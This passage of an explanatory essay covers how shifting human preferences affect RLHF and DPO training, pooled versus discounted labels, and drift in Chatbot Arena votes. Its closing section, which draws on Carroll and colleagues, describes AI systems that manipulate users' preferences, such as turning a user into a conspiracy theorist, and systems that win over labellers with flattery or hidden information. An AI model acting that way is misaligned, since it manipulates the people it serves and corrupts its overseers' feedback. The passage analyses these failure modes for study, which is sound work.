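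Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that training can get closer to the two-stage result. They report that it agrees with people's preferences on new comparisons more often than DPO does. AuxDPO addresses the limits of the policy, but it still pools data from different periods.

### Reasons to use the limit anyway

The pooled estimate has advantages. It doesn't require dates, which many preference datasets lack. Simple fixed models often predict better than richer ones when each option appears in few comparisons. If preferences have changed only a little, old labels are still useful evidence about current preferences.

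How little is a little? Suppose Ruth gives n labels in each of two years, and her utility difference changes by a small amount δ in between. An estimate from the second year alone has a variance of about 1/(n·p·(1−p)), where p is her win rate. Pooling both years halves the variance but leaves the estimate off target by about δ/2. For estimating her current difference, pooling has the smaller expected squared error when

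δ²/4 < 1/(2·n·p·(1−p)), or δ < √( 2/(n·p·(1−p)) )

For a win rate of 72 per cent, pooling is better if the change is smaller than about 0.3 with 100 labels a year, or about 0.03 with 10,000. A small project therefore has a strong reason to keep old labels, while a large one has little reason to and could discard them.

The main argument against the limit is that each period's weight depends on how many labels were collected in it, and nobody chose those weights. A company collects more labels when it has a larger budget, a launch coming up or a new contractor. None of these is a reason for Ruth's opinions in that month to count for more. A team might reasonably decide to give last year's preferences a third of the weight, but with a pooled fit it probably doesn't know what weight it gave them.

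A practical reply is that any alternative needs weights too. Weighting every month equally, or giving the latest month all the weight, is also a choice that someone could dispute, but it is at least visible.

### Discounting old labels

Son and colleagues choose the present. They tested their discounted version of DPO on datasets in which they had created the drift themselves.

One dataset used prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection for training language models. The researchers randomly assigned 10,000 comparisons to 100 time steps and labelled them with two existing reward models, PairRM before a change point (step 51, 66 or 81) and ArmoRM from then on. All the test labels came from ArmoRM. The researchers also varied the fraction of training comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from half to all.

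With a discount factor of 0.95 per time step, the value they used here, the effective mixture of labels changes greatly:

| Change point | Share of labels from after the change | Same share after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Ordinary training failed to learn the new preferences when they differed greatly from the old ones, and it did worse the later the change came. Its accuracy on the test labels was up to 20 percentage points lower than that of discounted training, which stayed above 50 per cent throughout. This is to be expected, because if the change comes at step 81 and every label flips, four fifths of the training labels contradict the test labels.

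The two methods did about equally well when at most 70 per cent of the comparisons changed, and they also matched on data with no drift. This supports pooling when drift is mild, but it also suggests that discounting hurts performance little, although in principle it reduces statistical precision. With 10,000 labels spread evenly over 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.95 gives about the same precision as 3,850 equally weighted labels.

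To test gradual drift, Son and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. The labels followed opinion in the United States for the first third of the period, shifted step by step over the middle third, and followed Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. The researchers kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, and tested on questions not in the training data. Discounted training was more than 60 per cent accurate, and ordinary training about 55 per cent. On a third dataset, where the labels drifted from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the gap was more than 10 points.

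They also tried writing the time step into each prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn how preferences depended on it. This made no meaningful difference on the survey questions. One likely reason is that the test used step 101, which the model had never seen. The model would have had to learn that preferences persist from one step to the next, and nothing in the loss function encourages this, whereas discounting builds in that assumption.

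A discount factor that works for one history can discount old labels too slowly for another. Suppose Ruth's difference changes from 3 to −1 at step 81. The ordinary limit is then 1.49. Discounting at 0.95 lowers it to 0.05, which is still positive, so at a penalty of 0.1 the system gives the formal answer 61 per cent of the time. Her old preference was so much stronger than her new one that the old labels keep the limit positive with 35 per cent of the weight.

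All the drift in these experiments is simulated. In two of the datasets, the labels come from reward models, and the shift from American to Japanese opinion replaces one population with another instead of following people who change their minds. The language model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. The experiments show that a pooled fit fails when drift is strong and recent, but they don't measure how often strong and recent drift occurs in practice.

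### Drift in real votes

Results from real, dated labels are more mixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only battles between models whose versions never changed, so a trend in the verdicts must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

Voters on the site can choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

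The researchers could also follow individual voters through an identifier derived from the network address, though several people may share an address. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month, so newcomers replacing old voters can't explain all of it. People who arrived later also gave more "both are bad" verdicts from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

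Relative preferences hardly changed. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 points a month. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only differences between options, so a standard that rises equally for every answer doesn't change its utilities. This supports using a fit to the decisive votes, provided that the battles that now end in "both are bad" would have gone the same way as the rest. Chen and colleagues note that a rising threshold doesn't guarantee this.

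The effect of "both are bad" verdicts on the estimate depends on how the analyst counts them. Suppose the stronger model wins 70 per cent of the decisive votes, a log-odds of 0.85, and the fit counts each "both are bad" as half a win for either side. Leaving ordinary ties aside, a rise in these verdicts from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent would reduce the estimated difference from 0.70 to 0.63, even though nobody had changed their view of which model is better. Labels that only record whether an answer is acceptable are more vulnerable to changing standards, since the same label means something different in 2024 than in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this with pairs of unchanged models that people judge in every period. When they used other models' battles to estimate how harshly people judged each month, and removed that effect, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to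 0.19.

These votes are the closest thing here to a direct test of drift, but a flat average can hide changes that cancel out. If some voters came to prefer brief answers while others came to prefer detailed ones, the stronger model's share might not change. The votes also end in August 2024, so they can't show how people judge newer models. Voters judge each answer immediately, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such judgments can mislead when an answer's consequences appear only later. It calls for feedback that follows people over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in raters' own state may explain some of the disagreement that standard training treats as noise around a fixed preference.

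### Which self should a system serve?

Discounting gets a system closer to what people want now, but whether that is the right aim is a separate question. Carroll and colleagues study this question in a setting where the AI can also change what the person wants. They compare eight notions of alignment, each specifying whose evaluation should count at every moment of an interaction.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main objection |
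|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Pays the AI to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can still make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
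| Constrained real-time reward | The present self, provided that the AI leaves the course of preferences unchanged | Often so cautious that doing nothing is the only option |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Makes the AI less capable, and some manipulation works in a single step |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still lead the person away from that self |
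| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | If the selves disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies |

Two of their examples explain most of the objections. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure gives a reward of -100 under his current preferences, and each later one gives +100 under his new preferences. An AI that maximizes real-time reward over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Derek, whose case is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there. So maximizing initial reward, which was supposed to remove any incentive to influence him, creates one in this case.

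Like an initial or privileged reward, a pooled reward is one fixed function used to judge every moment. If the labels were collected before deployment, it can lock people into what they used to want, as an initial reward can. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not help, because a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same. Unlike an initial reward, though, the pooled reward may not match what Ruth wanted at any time. It also lacks the justification of a privileged reward, which someone has at least chosen as correct. Son and colleagues place their own method between initial and privileged rewards, because it privileges present preferences but will give future users a system fitted to their past ones.

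The pooled reward also resembles the natural shifts reward in that both average over several selves. The resemblance is close only if the AI had no influence on the labellers, each state's share of the labels matches how likely that state is at every future step, and drift is small enough for the pooled limit to approximate an average of utilities.

The pooled estimate differs more from the remaining notions. A real-time reward would have to follow Ruth when she changes her mind, which a fixed function can't do, and pooling doesn't constrain influence. Whether a system is myopic depends on how many steps ahead developers train it to optimize, which they can choose with any reward. Carroll and colleagues do liken the usual training of chatbots on human feedback to final reward, because labellers judge an answer after they have read it, and a system might win them over with flattery or by hiding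 information. Each label is then a final verdict on one answer, but a pool of such verdicts from several years is not anyone's final verdict.

The pooled reward also fails the test behind ParetoUD if "doing nothing" means leaving the reference model as it is, with half its answers formal. Moving to 98.9 per cent formal answers raises the average utility of first-year Ruth from 1.5 to 2.97 but lowers that of second-year Ruth from −0.5 to −0.99. Only the untrained reference model passes, because any increase in formal answers harms her later self and any decrease harms her earlier one.
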